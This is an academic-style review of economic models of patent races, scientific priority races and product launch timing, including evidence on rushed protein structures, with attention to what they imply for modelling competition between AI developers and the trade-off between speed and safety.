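# Speed and quality in patent races and product development, and what they suggest for models of AI races

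## Patent races, launch timing and the meaning of quality

A patent race is a contest in which firms spend on research and the first to succeed takes all or most of the prize. Economists built the standard mathematical models of such contests between 1979 and 1982, mainly to find out how the number of competing firms affects the pace of innovation. In these models the invention is fixed, and only its arrival date and the winner can vary. Management scientists and other economists have studied a related problem, the launch of a product that improves for as long as the firm keeps working on it. The firm must choose its *time to market* (the time from the start of development to the launch), and launching earlier means launching a worse product.

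Both bodies of work bear on newer research that models AI races. An AI race model is a mathematical model in which rival developers of artificial intelligence choose how fast to advance, or how much care to take, and haste raises the chance of serious harm. Encoding safety means choosing how to represent safety, and its effect on speed, profit and risk, mathematically in such a model.

Some AI race models are based directly on patent race models. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose their speed of development under a shared risk of disaster, and their literature review begins with the early patent race papers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds on the same papers to ask why competing AI laboratories go faster than they would under a limit that bound them all. Firms in many industries have also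 had to choose between launching early and launching well, and their defects, recalls and profits are on record. These records are useful because there are no comparable ones for finished AI races.

### Quality, reliability and safety

The older literature uses "quality" loosely, which matters when the subject is AI. Here, quality means what buyers value in a product and can judge, at least in part, before or soon after purchase. Reliability is the chance that a product works without failure for a stated time. It is part of quality, but buyers often cannot observe it at the time of purchase. In AI race models, safety means whatever lowers the chance that a system causes serious harm, including harm to people who never bought or used it.

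The owner of a gas boiler knows within a week how quickly it heats the house. The owner also cares whether it will run for ten winters without a breakdown, but finds that out too late for it to affect the choice of boiler. If the boiler leaks carbon monoxide into the flat next door, it endangers people who had no part in choosing it.

A firm has less reason to care about durability than about performance, and less still about harm to people who don't buy its product. Buyers pay more for a boiler that heats well, and they pay for durability as far as they can judge it from reviews, warranties or the maker's name. Neighbours harmed by a leak pay the maker nothing, so a firm maximising profit ignores their losses unless the law or public anger makes it bear the cost. A finding that competition raises or lowers quality therefore doesn't establish the same effect on safety without evidence that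 firms face the same pressure over both.

### The memoryless race

The basic model of a patent race uses the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. *Market Structure and Innovation*, a survey of the field by Castañeda (1993), gives the hazard rate as P′(t)/(1 − P(t)), where P(t) is the probability that a firm has made its discovery by time t. A firm with a hazard rate of 0.1 a year that has not yet succeeded has a chance of a little over 0.8 percent of succeeding in the coming month. Gan applies the same arithmetic to catastrophe, where a hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 percent.

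Suppose the firm's hazard rate stays at a constant level h as long as its spending is constant. The time to success then follows an exponential distribution, with a probability of 1 − e^(−ht) of success by time t and an average wait of 1/h. At a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, the average wait is ten years. The expected remaining wait does not shorten as time passes. A firm that has searched without success for ten years can still expect to search for ten more, because the model assumes that nothing it learned earlier improves its odds.

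Economists call this a *memoryless* race, and it makes the mathematics easy. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that the contest looks the same at every moment until somebody makes the discovery, so a firm's best level of spending never changes. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that this is hardly a race, since no firm can pull ahead.

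If rival firms' projects are independent, the hazard rate of the first success is the sum of the firms' individual rates, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of that sum. Two firms with hazard rates of 0.1 a year have a combined rate of 0.2, so the expected wait for the first success is 5 years, and each firm wins half the time. If one firm doubles its rate, the combined rate rises to 0.3, the expected wait falls to 3.3 years, and that firm wins two times in three.

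Let V be the value of the prize on the day of the discovery, r the interest rate, h the firm's own hazard rate, and a the combined hazard rate of its rivals. The expected value of the prize today, before any costs, is V·h/(a + h + r). The interest rate has the same effect as adding a rival with hazard rate r, because waiting lowers the prize's present value just as the risk of losing to that rival would lower its expected value.

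With a prize of 100 million dollars and an interest rate of 5 percent, each of the two equal firms has an expected payoff of 40 million. If one doubles its rate, its expected payoff rises to about 57 million and its rival's falls to about 29 million. Of the 17 million the faster firm gains, more than 11 million is its rival's loss, and about 6 million comes from the invention arriving earlier. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, concluded more generally that each firm in such a race spends more than is best for society, because it counts all of its own gain and ignores the losses its speed causes the others. The waste in this model is duplicated research, and nobody outside the race is harmed.

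Identical firms can settle on the same effort in this contest because the date of invention is random, so spending a little more only slightly improves a firm's chance of winning. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, in work from 1980, also examined a race in which spending buys a definite date of invention. *The Timing of Innovation* (Reinganum 1989), the standard handbook survey, treats that version as a kind of auction in which a bid is in effect a promised date. Identical firms cannot settle on identical bids in that auction, because a firm that bid slightly more would win everything.

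### Paying up front or paying as the work runs

How hard, then, does each firm try as more rivals enter? Two famous papers, published a year apart, gave opposite answers.

In Loury's race a firm makes one payment, x, at the start, and that payment fixes its hazard rate h(x) for good. Its expected profit is

V·h(x)/(a + r + h(x)) − x.

When another rival joins, a goes up. An extra dollar of research then buys less, because a firm with more rivals is less likely to finish first, so each firm reduces its payment. This result depends on the firms being well matched. A firm whose own hazard rate exceeded the sum of the interest rate and all its rivals' hazard rates would respond to an increase in a by spending more. This cannot happen among two or more equal firms.

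Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, a reformulation that kept Loury's title, changed the payment terms and left almost everything else alone. The firm pays a fixed sum F to enter and then spends x per year until somebody wins, at which point the spending stops. Expected profit becomes

(V·h(x) − x)/(a + r + h(x)) − F.

More rivals still make the prize less likely, but they also bring the end of the race forward, and with it the end of the bills. That is half of the explanation. The other half is easier to see from the condition for the best level of spending, which Castañeda derives. Let W stand for what it is worth to be still in the race, entry fee already paid and nothing yet found. The firm raises its spending until

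h′(x)·(V − W) = 1.

Spending one more dollar a year raises a firm's hazard rate of discovery by h′(x). A discovery replaces W, the value of still being in the race, with the prize, V. New rivals lower W but don't change V, so the gain from winning, V − W, grows and each firm spends more.

The size of the reversal can be seen in an example where a firm's hazard rate rises with the square root of its spending, the interest rate is 5 percent, and the prize in each version is set so that two firms each settle on a hazard rate of 0.1. Under Loury's terms, adding a third firm lowers each firm's hazard rate to about 0.092 and its spending by about 16 percent. Under Lee and Wilde's terms, adding a third firm raises each firm's hazard rate to about 0.111 and its spending by about 23 percent.

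In both versions the first discovery arrives sooner, after about 3.6 years with Loury's payment and 3.0 years with Lee and Wilde's, compared with 5 years with two firms. In Loury's race the added competitor more than makes up for everyone's reduced effort. (The general results in both papers require a stability condition, roughly that firms do not overreact to one another.) Lee and Wilde listed four main conclusions of Loury's and found that two of them depended on the payment terms. These were the effect of rivalry on effort and the finding that, under free entry and with increasing returns at small scale, firms run their laboratories below the most efficient size. The other two, that each firm spends too much and that there are too many firms, hold under either payment.

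Castañeda attributes the change of sign in firms' reactions "entirely" to "the specification of the cost function". Whether firms in the model pay at the start or along the way decides whether competition makes each of them work harder or ease off. That should worry anyone who builds a race model of something new, because the choice is easy to treat as a minor detail. Castañeda recommends choosing by industry, and using the up-front version where research consists mainly of building laboratories and buying expensive equipment. An AI developer seems to pay in both ways, committing money to data centres well in advance and then paying for staff and electricity month by month, so neither version is an obvious default.

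The assumption of no memory matters just as much. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, relaxed it by writing the hazard rate as λu + γz^ψ, where u is current effort and z is the stock of knowledge from past effort, which may slowly decay. Setting γ to zero brings back the memoryless race. With γ above zero, a firm tends to ease off as its knowledge grows, because that knowledge itself adds to its chance of success, and the firm that is behind eventually puts in more effort than the leader.

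Earlier models represented memory differently, by dividing the research into stages, and reached nearly the opposite result. In the versions without chance, the slightest lead makes the other firm give up at once. When chance affects each stage, the follower spends less than the leader and tends to fall further behind. Doraszelski thought the pattern in his own model was closer to at least some real contests. After the company Celera Genomics announced in 1998 that it would sequence the human genome first, the publicly funded Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 rather than concede.

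Gilbert concludes that economists have many models of competition and research, with clear but differing predictions, and that the challenge is knowing which one fits a given market. For AI, the memoryless model looks like a convenient simplification. Developers carry code, data and experience from one system to the next, and it would be strange if none of that improved their odds of success.

### A prize that never varies

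In all of these races, whatever the payment terms or the role of memory, the winner's product is equally good. The value of the prize, V, is the same whether the discovery comes in the first year or the ninth, and whether the firm worked carefully or in a rush. More effort only brings the discovery forward. A firm in Loury's model can spend too much, but it cannot sacrifice quality for speed. Doraszelski acknowledges in a footnote that a discovery may need further investment before it becomes a marketable product, and he includes the later costs of marketing in the value of the prize. Treating quality as fixed is a fair simplification for a study of research budgets, but a study of haste has to examine how speed affects quality.

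Patent-race models also differ from AI races in who can lose. The firms that come second forfeit the prize and, in Loury's version, what they spent pursuing it, but a faster race harms nobody outside it. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish their AI model from earlier patent-race models because research itself creates a danger of disaster for both firms. For simplicity, they assume that the firms consider only their own lost profits, so harm to outsiders, which the definition of safety above includes, still does not affect the firms' decisions.

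Economists have done more to close the gap about quality than the other gap. The simplest fix is to keep the race but let the work improve with the time spent on it. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) does this for scientists who compete to publish first.

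## Racing for priority with unfinished work

The core of Hill and Stein's model comes from *Researcher's Dilemma*, by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017). A researcher has a breakthrough at a random moment. The idea is worth nothing at first and gains value while she develops it, a period called *maturation*. Whoever discloses first, by publishing, filing for a patent or launching a product, takes the whole reward. In patent-race models, firms choose how hard to search, and an invention is finished when they find it. The researcher here can't control when her breakthrough comes, and decides only how long to develop the idea before disclosing it.

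In 1856 Charles Darwin noticed a paper by Alfred Russel Wallace and wavered between a complete account of natural selection and a short summary that would secure his claim. Two years later a parcel from Wallace convinced him he was about to lose priority, and he settled for the short version.

### When to stop improving an idea

The researcher knows when her own breakthrough came, what further work would add to it, and how often people in her position have breakthroughs. She doesn't know whether her rival already has one unless he publishes, in which case she has already lost priority.

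Let L(m) be the present value of being first after a maturation time of m. A little more work raises that value at the rate L′(m), but the rival may publish in the meantime, and then she loses all of L(m). In the simplest version the rival's breakthroughs have a constant hazard rate λ. If he also lets every idea mature for the same length of time, the hazard rate of his publishing is λ too. She should stop when

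L′(m)/L(m) = λ.

In words, she keeps working for as long as her idea gains value, in percentage terms, faster than the risk of losing it accumulates.

Suppose a researcher's idea reaches a share 1 − e^(−m) of its full quality after m years of work, so each additional month adds less than the one before. The interest rate is 5 percent a year, and the rival's hazard rate of publishing is 0.1 a year. After one year, another month of work raises the idea's present value by about 4 percent, while the risk that the rival publishes during that month is 0.8 percent. After two years, another month adds only 0.8 percent, about the same as the risk, so she publishes with the idea at 87 percent of its full quality. Without a rival, she would have worked for three years and reached 95 percent.

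More competitors shorten maturation because their hazard rates add up. With nine such rivals, the researcher in this example publishes after less than nine months, when the idea is about half as good as it could be.

Secrecy reduces the pressure to publish early. If both researchers knew that both had just had the breakthrough, each would want to publish slightly before the other, and Bobtcheff and colleagues show that maturation time would fall to zero. A researcher who doesn't know whether she has a rival can take some time to develop her work. Firms that watch each other's progress closely may therefore be under more pressure than scientists who work in secret, even with the same number of competitors.

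The full model drops the simplifying assumption of a constant hazard rate. If breakthroughs become more frequent over time, researchers who have their ideas later spend less time developing them. Better tools for developing ideas have the opposite effect, because each month of work then adds more. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore warn anyone who measures productivity by patents per dollar of research that the number can rise merely because inventors file sooner.

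Rivals may also differ in ability. The one who has breakthroughs more often lets her ideas mature longer, because her slower rival is less of a threat to her than she is to him. If she becomes faster still, he rushes even more. Bobtcheff and colleagues see a possible example in American mathematics after 1992, when highly skilled Soviet mathematicians arrived. Americans who worked on the same problems published less, and their papers attracted fewer citations. The drop in citations fits the model, though this is not a clean test of it.

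### A field that grades its own work

Testing such a model requires a field where the quality of the work is measured separately from its importance. Hill and Stein found one in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Most do so by growing a crystal of the protein, firing X-rays at it, and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystal or the fitting usually gives a better structure. Journals require authors to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which held nearly 150,000 of them by the end of the study period.

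Hill and Stein combined three of the archive's measures into one index of quality:

- *Resolution* is the finest detail that the X-ray data can show, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 ångströms one can tell individual atoms apart; above 4 their positions mean nothing.
- *R-free* is the mismatch between the model and a tenth of the data that the scientist set aside before fitting. A perfect fit scores 0 and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
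- The third measure is the share of the protein's building blocks that sit at physically implausible angles, which usually points to mistakes.

The archive's software calculates or checks all three, so authors cannot flatter their own work.

Hill and Stein also model the decision to start a project, which Bobtcheff and colleagues leave out. Projects differ in *potential*, meaning how much acclaim a perfect result would bring, and scientists invest more in trying to start the promising ones. Potential multiplies the reward for hasty and careful work by the same factor, so it affects when scientists stop working on a project only by attracting rivals. A scientist who was sure she had no rivals would have no more reason to hurry with an important protein than with an obscure one.

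They measured each structure's potential indirectly, by predicting how often other scientists would cite it from facts known before the work began, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein. The prediction accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in actual citation ranks. They then compared structures at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted potential. They measured speed as the time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure. This leaves out the time spent growing a crystal, which is often long.

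About 6 percent of low-potential structures ended in a documented race, meaning that the losing team had already deposited its own version when the winner's became public. The figure was almost 4 percentage points higher for high-potential structures. The table gives the differences in speed and quality, converted from Hill and Stein's estimates. Quality is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely structures differ.

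| Comparison | Time to deposit | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High against low potential | 2.4 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| The same, allowing for the protein's size | 2.3 months shorter | 0.6 lower |
| The same, within one lead scientist's projects | 1.5 months shorter (could be chance) | 0.5 lower |
| The same, beyond the difference found in groups with weak priority motives | 4.3 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
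| Human against other proteins | 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |

Individual lead scientists do worse work on their more important projects, so any tendency of careless scientists to choose fashionable proteins can explain only part of the pattern. The pattern also holds within individual journals.

### Rushed, or just harder?

Important proteins might be harder to solve well. Hill and Stein first addressed this by controlling for size, since larger proteins are harder to crystallise and model. Size strongly predicted quality, but controlling for it reduced the estimated effect of potential by only about a tenth. However, size is a rough measure of difficulty, and a protein can be difficult for reasons that nobody records.

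Their better answer uses a comparison group. Since the early 2000s, publicly funded structural-genomics groups have solved protein structures to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and to make later work easier. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures in the sample, against 83 percent for other scientists, so coming first should matter less to them. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for these groups too, so any extra drop in quality on important proteins among the other scientists is more plausibly the result of racing.

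Structural-genomics groups and other scientists did about equally good work on low-potential proteins. As potential rose, the other scientists' quality fell faster, by an extra 0.4 standard deviations between low and high potential. They also spent less time on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while the structural-genomics groups spent slightly more.

The structural-genomics groups were more than a year faster on average, even though they had less reason to hurry. Hill and Stein say this is mainly because other scientists usually wait until they have drafted a paper before depositing a structure. A short time to deposit can therefore indicate haste only when comparing important with unimportant proteins within the same kind of organisation, not when comparing different kinds.

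Quality also fell with potential inside the structural-genomics groups, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Important proteins may be harder in some way that size doesn't capture, in which case 0.4 is the right figure for the effect of competition. Or these groups may have cared somewhat about being first, in which case the effect could be as large as about 0.65. Hill and Stein prefer 0.4 and regard it as a conservative lower bound, but it is one only if hidden difficulty rises equally with potential in both sets, which is hard to verify. The structural-genomics groups worked on smaller, less studied proteins, and a group that aims for broad coverage may find it easier to drop a difficult protein than a laboratory whose reputation depends on one would.

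A more direct test gives the theory less support. Hill and Stein compared structures that were in a documented race with structures that were not, and found that the racing teams had finished about five months sooner but the quality of their work was practically the same. They attributed the weak result to measurement, arguing that scientists respond to the competition they fear while they work, and that a documented race is a noisy sign of it. They therefore used human proteins, which draw more competition because of their medical uses and seem if anything slightly simpler than others, to produce the estimates in the last row of the table. This approach is reasonable, but noise cannot fully explain the weak result. Noise should shrink the estimates for speed and quality by similar factors, yet switching to the human-protein method multiplies the speed estimate by about 12 and the quality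 estimate by almost 400.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with structural biologists and scientists from other fields that randomly varied how important or how competitive an imagined project was. Respondents expected more rivals on important projects, and those who believed competition was strong planned to work faster and run fewer quality checks. Answers about imagined projects are weaker evidence than behaviour, but random assignment rules out project difficulty as an explanation. Together with the structural-genomics comparison, the experiment makes a good case that fear of losing priority lowers quality, though it is less certain by how much.

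### Paying for the work twice

A difference of 0.4 standard deviations can determine whether a structure is good enough to use. A rough model is often enough to understand what a protein does, but a chemist designing a drug around it needs a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or better and an R-free of 0.25 or lower. Outside the structural-genomics groups, about 35 percent of the structures in the sample missed the resolution threshold and 45 percent missed the R-free threshold. Fewer drugs target proteins whose best available structure falls short of these thresholds.

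Later teams make up most of the lost quality by solving the same protein again. This costs more than if the first team had slowed down, because it usually requires an entirely new experiment, at around $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that racing had left in a poor state. At $120,000 each, that would pay for about 19,000 to 55,000 repeat experiments. Other assumptions about the cost of an experiment widen the estimate to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

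Structural biology differs from product markets in ways that matter for safety. Every structure comes with its experimental data, and in 2014 the archive ran its quality checks on everything it already held, including decades-old work. Buyers rarely get such an audit of a product. Errors are also easier to fix in science, since a second team can replace a poor structure without anyone's permission, while a defective product is already in its owners' hands. And a poor protein structure wastes money and delays drug research but rarely injures anyone. The damage is roughly limited to the cost of repeating the experiment, but irreversible harm has no such limit.

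Hill and Stein's model has stronger incentives for careful work than many markets do. Credit in the model is proportional to quality, so a scientist who rushes loses some of her own reward. The stopping condition counts only improvements that raise L, so even without rivals, a firm that followed it would skip a month of work that would protect other people but earn the firm nothing.

### Credit for coming second

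One remedy is to reward the runner-up more. In Hill and Stein's model, the second team gets a share of the credit, and projects mature for longer as the gap between the two rewards narrows. Suppose a researcher certainly has a rival, who may have started up to a year before or after her. If the runner-up receives a share c of the winner's credit, the researcher should publish when her project's value is growing at a rate of (1 − c)/(1 + c) a year. With the learning curve and interest rate used earlier, she publishes after 8 months, at 49 percent of full quality, if second place earns nothing. If it earns half the winner's credit, she publishes after 15 months, at 72 percent.

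Giving the runner-up some credit also makes the project more attractive to start, which can draw in rivals. In this model, the pressure to hurry depends on the chance of having a rival multiplied by the share of credit the loser misses out on. If half credit for the runner-up raised the chance of a rival from 50% to 100%, the researcher would hurry exactly as much as before.

Scientists already receive a good deal of credit for coming second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied structural biologists who lost a race. Their projects are nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal and receive 21 percent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*. Measured by citations, c is therefore about 0.8. Documented races are also rare in the protein data, so scientists in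 the model would have little reason to rush. Scientists who rush anyway either fear losing more than the citation penalty would justify or face many more rivals than the records show. An older survey that Hill and Stein cite supports the second explanation, since nearly two-thirds of the scientists in it had lost at least one race.

Bobtcheff and colleagues make a similar case for second-tier and specialist journals, which give the losers somewhere to publish, so everyone can take more time. They also propose larger rewards for excellent work. If the best journals or funders reward a very good result much more than a decent one, another month of work adds more to L, and the researcher accepts a greater risk of losing. Her rivals benefit too, because a patient opponent is less of a threat. The two remedies can conflict, since a generous reward for the runner-up may weaken the incentive to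 do outstanding work.

For patents, the corresponding remedy is weaker protection for the winner. Bobtcheff and colleagues describe a 2014 model by Hopenhayn and Squintani in which weaker patents reduce competition, lead firms to file later, and may leave society better off. Legal scholars have long worried that rewarding the first to file encourages inventors to file before refining their inventions, according to a review of Hill and Stein's work published on the legal site Jotwell. Support for all these remedies is mainly theoretical. Hill and Stein compare proteins and research groups rather than studying a journal or patent office that changed how it rewards those who come second.

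## One firm's choice of launch date when quality grows with development time

In most product markets, unlike in a race for priority, a firm that launches after its rival can still sell its product, but it loses time on the market by waiting. Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996), in *New Product Development*, built what they believed was the first mathematical model of the trade-off between that lost time and a better product.

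Cohen and colleagues had in mind software, computer hardware and consumer electronics, where products go out of date quickly and buyers respond to better performance. A McKinsey study they cite found that companies lost an average of 33 percent of after-tax profit when they shipped six months late, but only 3.5 percent when they overspent on development by 50 percent.

### Share gained against sales lost

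In the model, a firm can sell its new product until a fixed date T, when the product becomes worthless. Performance is a single number that starts at zero and rises by a constant g each month of development. The firm chooses a launch time t, and performance stays at gt from then on. Each month of development is therefore a month of lost sales. The size of the team is fixed, so the firm can't speed up development by hiring.

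(The full model splits development into a design stage and a process stage, which covers prototypes and testing. If the improvements from the two stages simply add up, the firm should give as much time as it can to the more productive one, so a single rate g is enough here.)

A rival product with performance R is on sale throughout. The firm's share of the market is its own performance divided by the sum of the two:

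s(t) = gt/(gt + R).

The formula comes from a standard model of consumer choice in which tastes vary, so some people buy even the worse product. Each further improvement adds less market share than the one before.

Let M be the profit margin that the whole market would bring in a month, and w the monthly cost of the development team. The firm's profit is

M·s(t)·(T − t) − w·t.

Working for another month raises the firm's share for the rest of the window. It also costs the firm a month of sales at its current share, plus a month of wages. The firm should launch when the two sides are equal:

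M·s′(t)·(T − t) = M·s(t) + w.

Putting in the share formula and solving for the launch date gives

t = [√(M·R·(gT + R)/(M + w)) − R]/g.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with a window of 10, an improvement rate of 0.2, a rival performance of 1, a market worth 1 and a labour cost of 0.01. If time is in months and money in millions of dollars, the firm should launch after about 3.6 months, with a performance of 0.72 and 42 percent of the market. At that point, more work would raise its share at a rate of 6.7 percentage points a month. Over the remaining 6.4 months, the added share is worth about $430,000, which matches the cost of another month of development, $420,000 in lost sales and $10,000 in wages.

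If the window halves to 5 months, the formula gives a launch at 2.0 months. (The paper prints 3.7 months for the longer window and 2.1 for the shorter one, which are the values without the labour cost.) Development time falls by less than half, so it takes up a larger share of the window, 41 percent instead of 36 percent. The product is still much worse, with a performance of 0.41.

Doubling the market in the example moves the launch by less than a day, although Cohen and colleagues conclude that high demand and high margins favour a better product over a faster one. Market size multiplies the gain from waiting and the lost sales by the same factor, much as potential does in Hill and Stein's model of scientists. Only the wage bill stays the same, and it is too small to move the launch much.

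The table applies the same formula to other values, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Launch (months) | Performance | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 0.72 | 42% |
| Window of 5 months | 2.0 | 0.41 | 29% |
| Improvement rate 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.22 | 55% |
| Improvement rate 0.02 | 4.5 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Improvement rate 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Rival performance 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.36 | 78% |
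| Rival performance 9 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 9% |
| Rival performance 100 | 2.5 | 0.49 | 0.5% |

### Faster teams that launch later

Cohen and colleagues show that when a firm learns to develop products faster, its product always improves, but the firm may launch it later rather than sooner.

A higher improvement rate has two opposing effects on the launch date. Each month of work adds more performance, which favors launching later, but the product also reaches a good market share earlier, so each month of delay costs more in lost sales. If the team is very slow, with a rate below 0.001 in the example, even the first month of work gains too little share to cover its wages, and the firm should not start. Just above that rate, the work is worth paying for only briefly. As the rate rises further, the firm should employ the team for longer and launch later.

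This happens only at improvement rates between about 0.001 and 0.022, far below the 0.2 in the example. In the example, it would not happen without a labour cost. A firm in the ordinary range that doubles its speed launches about two weeks earlier, with a product that is 69 percent better. The more useful half of the result seems to be that the firm gets most of the benefit of its new speed as higher quality.

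Cohen and colleagues also find that the firm should make its largest improvement when its rival is moderately strong. If the rival is weak, a mediocre product already wins most of the buyers, so further work adds little share. If the rival is very strong, another month of work wins so few buyers that the added sales barely cover the wages.

"Middling" can mislead here, because in the example the improvement peaks when the rival's performance is about 9, which is ten times as good as the product the firm launches. In what most people would call close competition, a stronger rival makes the firm work longer. Without a labour cost, the improvement has no peak and keeps growing as the rival gets stronger.

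The results on speed and rivalry are linked because, for a firm with nothing yet on sale, the launch date depends on the improvement rate and the rival's performance only through their ratio. Facing a rival ten times as good therefore has the same effect on timing as improving the product at a tenth of the rate.

### A firm with something already on sale

The example assumes that the firm has no existing product. If it has one, that product keeps earning until the new one replaces it, so a month of delay costs only the difference between the two products' earnings. If the current product is as good as the rival's and earns the same margin as its replacement will, the firm launches the replacement after 4.0 months. Cohen and colleagues find that having a product to replace delays the launch, and that the delay is longer when the existing product is better.

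They also simulated a rival whose product appears partway through the window. If the rival is due shortly after the firm's planned launch, the firm does better to wait, improve its product and launch at the same time. This makes sense for a firm whose existing product has the market to itself until then. A firm with nothing on sale has the opposite incentive. If the rival in the example arrived in month 4, such a firm should launch after about two weeks, with a performance of only 0.09, to have the market to itself until the rival arrives. This result is partly an artefact of the share formula, which gives the whole market to any product without a rival, however bad the product is.

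### Why break-even time misleads

Hewlett-Packard judged its development projects by *break-even time*, the time from the start of development until a product's revenue has repaid its development cost, and aimed to halve it. The measure seems a sensible compromise between speed and quality, because break-even time is longer both when a product launches late and when it sells slowly because it is poor.

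Cohen and colleagues prove that in their model a firm that minimises break-even time always launches too early. Break-even time is the launch date plus the time that sales then need to repay the wages:

t + w·t/(M·s(t)).

In the example, this comes to 1.01t + 0.05 months. It is shortest when t is near zero, so a firm trying to break even as quickly as possible should launch at once with an almost worthless product. Such a product costs almost nothing to develop and earns that back within days. The break-even target leaves out sales in the rest of the window, after the project has paid for itself, when a better product earns its profit.

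The example is extreme because the model includes no one-off cost of launching. Cohen and colleagues note that adding such a cost would make the break-even launch date later. If launching cost $1 million, the firm would break even soonest by launching after 2.2 months, with a performance of 0.44. Launching after 3.6 months would still be most profitable, and the firm would give up about 17 percent of its profit by launching at 2.2 months instead. The two dates are the same only if the project makes no profit.

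*An Analysis of Several New Product Performance Metrics* (Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho, 2000) examines three other targets and lets the firm choose how intensively to staff a project. An overly ambitious launch date leads the firm to use too many people and still deliver a weaker product. An overly ambitious performance target also leads to overstaffing, and the product launches too late for its market. A target for development cost can lead to a weak product that launches too soon. A team rewarded for any one of these measures is likely to sacrifice the others.

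### Catching up and getting there first

In the 1996 model, a firm trades off development time only against product performance. Bayus (1997), in *Speed-to-Market and New Product Performance Trade-offs*, added the cost of speeding up development and compared two situations.

In the first, a competitor has just launched and the firm must decide whether to rush out its own product. Developing a low-performance product quickly is best when the window is short, the competitor is weak and development is expensive. A weak competitor also shortens development in Cohen and colleagues' model, where a rival performance of 0.1 halves the development time. If sales are high and development costs fairly flat, the firm should still move quickly, but with a high-performance product.

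In the second situation, nobody has launched yet, and the firm can try to be first. This is worthwhile with a high-performance product when the window is long, sales are high and development costs are again fairly flat. Among the cases he considered, Bayus found none in which a firm should beat its competitor to market with a low-performance product.

In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, researchers give up quality to be first because the winner takes the whole reward. A firm that launches first with a poor product, by contrast, has to go on selling it after a better one arrives. Whether competition lowers quality in a market therefore depends heavily on how closely that market resembles a priority race.

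Bayus, Jain and Rao (1997), in *Too Little, Too Early*, studied the first companies to make *personal digital assistants*, pocket-sized computers operated with a pen. From this case they built a model of two firms that each choose when to enter the market and how good a product to launch. In the model, a firm enters first if it expects a larger market than its rival does or is better at development. Whether it also launches the better product depends on how strongly demand responds to performance. When the firms respond to each other's launch dates, even identical firms enter at different times with different products.

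Apple launched its handheld, the Newton MessagePad, in August 1993. Bayus, Jain and Rao compared their results with what the companies had done and judged that the Newton came out too early and performed too poorly.

The Newton's later history fits that verdict. The processor was slow and the batteries ran down quickly, according to EBSCO's *Personal Digital Assistants (PDA)*, and users often lost all their data when the batteries died. Apple revised the Newton several times without finding an acceptable combination of price and performance, and ended it in 1997. By then Palm, a later entrant, had overtaken it. The encyclopedia entry *PDAs & Smartphones* gives Palm 66 percent of the handheld market and the Newton 6 percent, citing the research firm Dataquest.

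The Newton's failure alone can't establish that a later launch would have been better for Apple. Palm designed its device differently, balancing battery life against processing power, so more months of work on the same Newton might not have produced a device like Palm's. Cohen and colleagues also don't test the formal results above in their 1996 paper. They suggest collecting development times and sales windows from several industries to see whether launch dates follow their square-root formula.

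### Defects that cost nothing

Cohen and colleagues chose their assumptions to suit fast-moving consumer technology, and some of them limit the model's use for studying safety. The model fixes the rival's performance, so the firm never has to consider that launching earlier might make its rival do the same. A model of one firm cannot show how two firms reacting to each other could end up with earlier launches and worse products than either would choose alone.

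Buyers in the model also see performance as soon as the product is on sale. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption suits products whose performance customers can easily verify. A shopper could test the Newton's speed in the store, but would learn only later what happened to the data when the batteries died. The firm in the model has no reason to spend time removing faults that buyers discover only after the purchase.

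In the model, the only penalty for a poor product is a smaller market share. It leaves out repair bills, recalls and injuries. Yet in their introduction, Cohen and colleagues describe how General Electric launched a refrigerator with a new type of compressor that failed in customers' homes, and had to recall and fix more than a million refrigerators. Observers later blamed the failure on launching too early. A firm using the model to choose a launch date would have given no weight to the expense of the recall and repairs.

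In the same example, suppose the firm is ready to launch after 3.6 months and an engineer proposes one more month of tests. The tests would make the product safer for outsiders but no more attractive to buyers, and they would cost the firm about $430,000 in wages and lost sales, or 16 percent of its profit.

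## Early low-quality entry and late high-quality entry

In Cohen and colleagues' model, a firm chooses its launch date against a rival whose product never changes. When both firms can choose, each must also decide whether it would rather launch first or second. Economists have found that in some markets both firms rush to launch first, and the winner gains nothing from being first. In others, one firm launches early with a weak product while its rival keeps working, launches a better one later and earns more.

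The staggered outcome depends on *vertical differentiation*, meaning that all buyers agree which product is better but differ in how much they will pay for it. Someone who only makes calls and someone who edits films would both choose the better of two phones at the same price, but only the film editor would pay much more for it. Two sellers can then serve different customers, and the difference in quality protects both from a price war.

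### Racing away the leader's profit

*Preemption* means acting earlier than one otherwise would, to act before a rival. The standard analysis is Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), in which two firms can each adopt a new technology once. The technology doesn't improve, but adopting it becomes cheaper with time. The first firm to adopt earns extra profit until the second follows.

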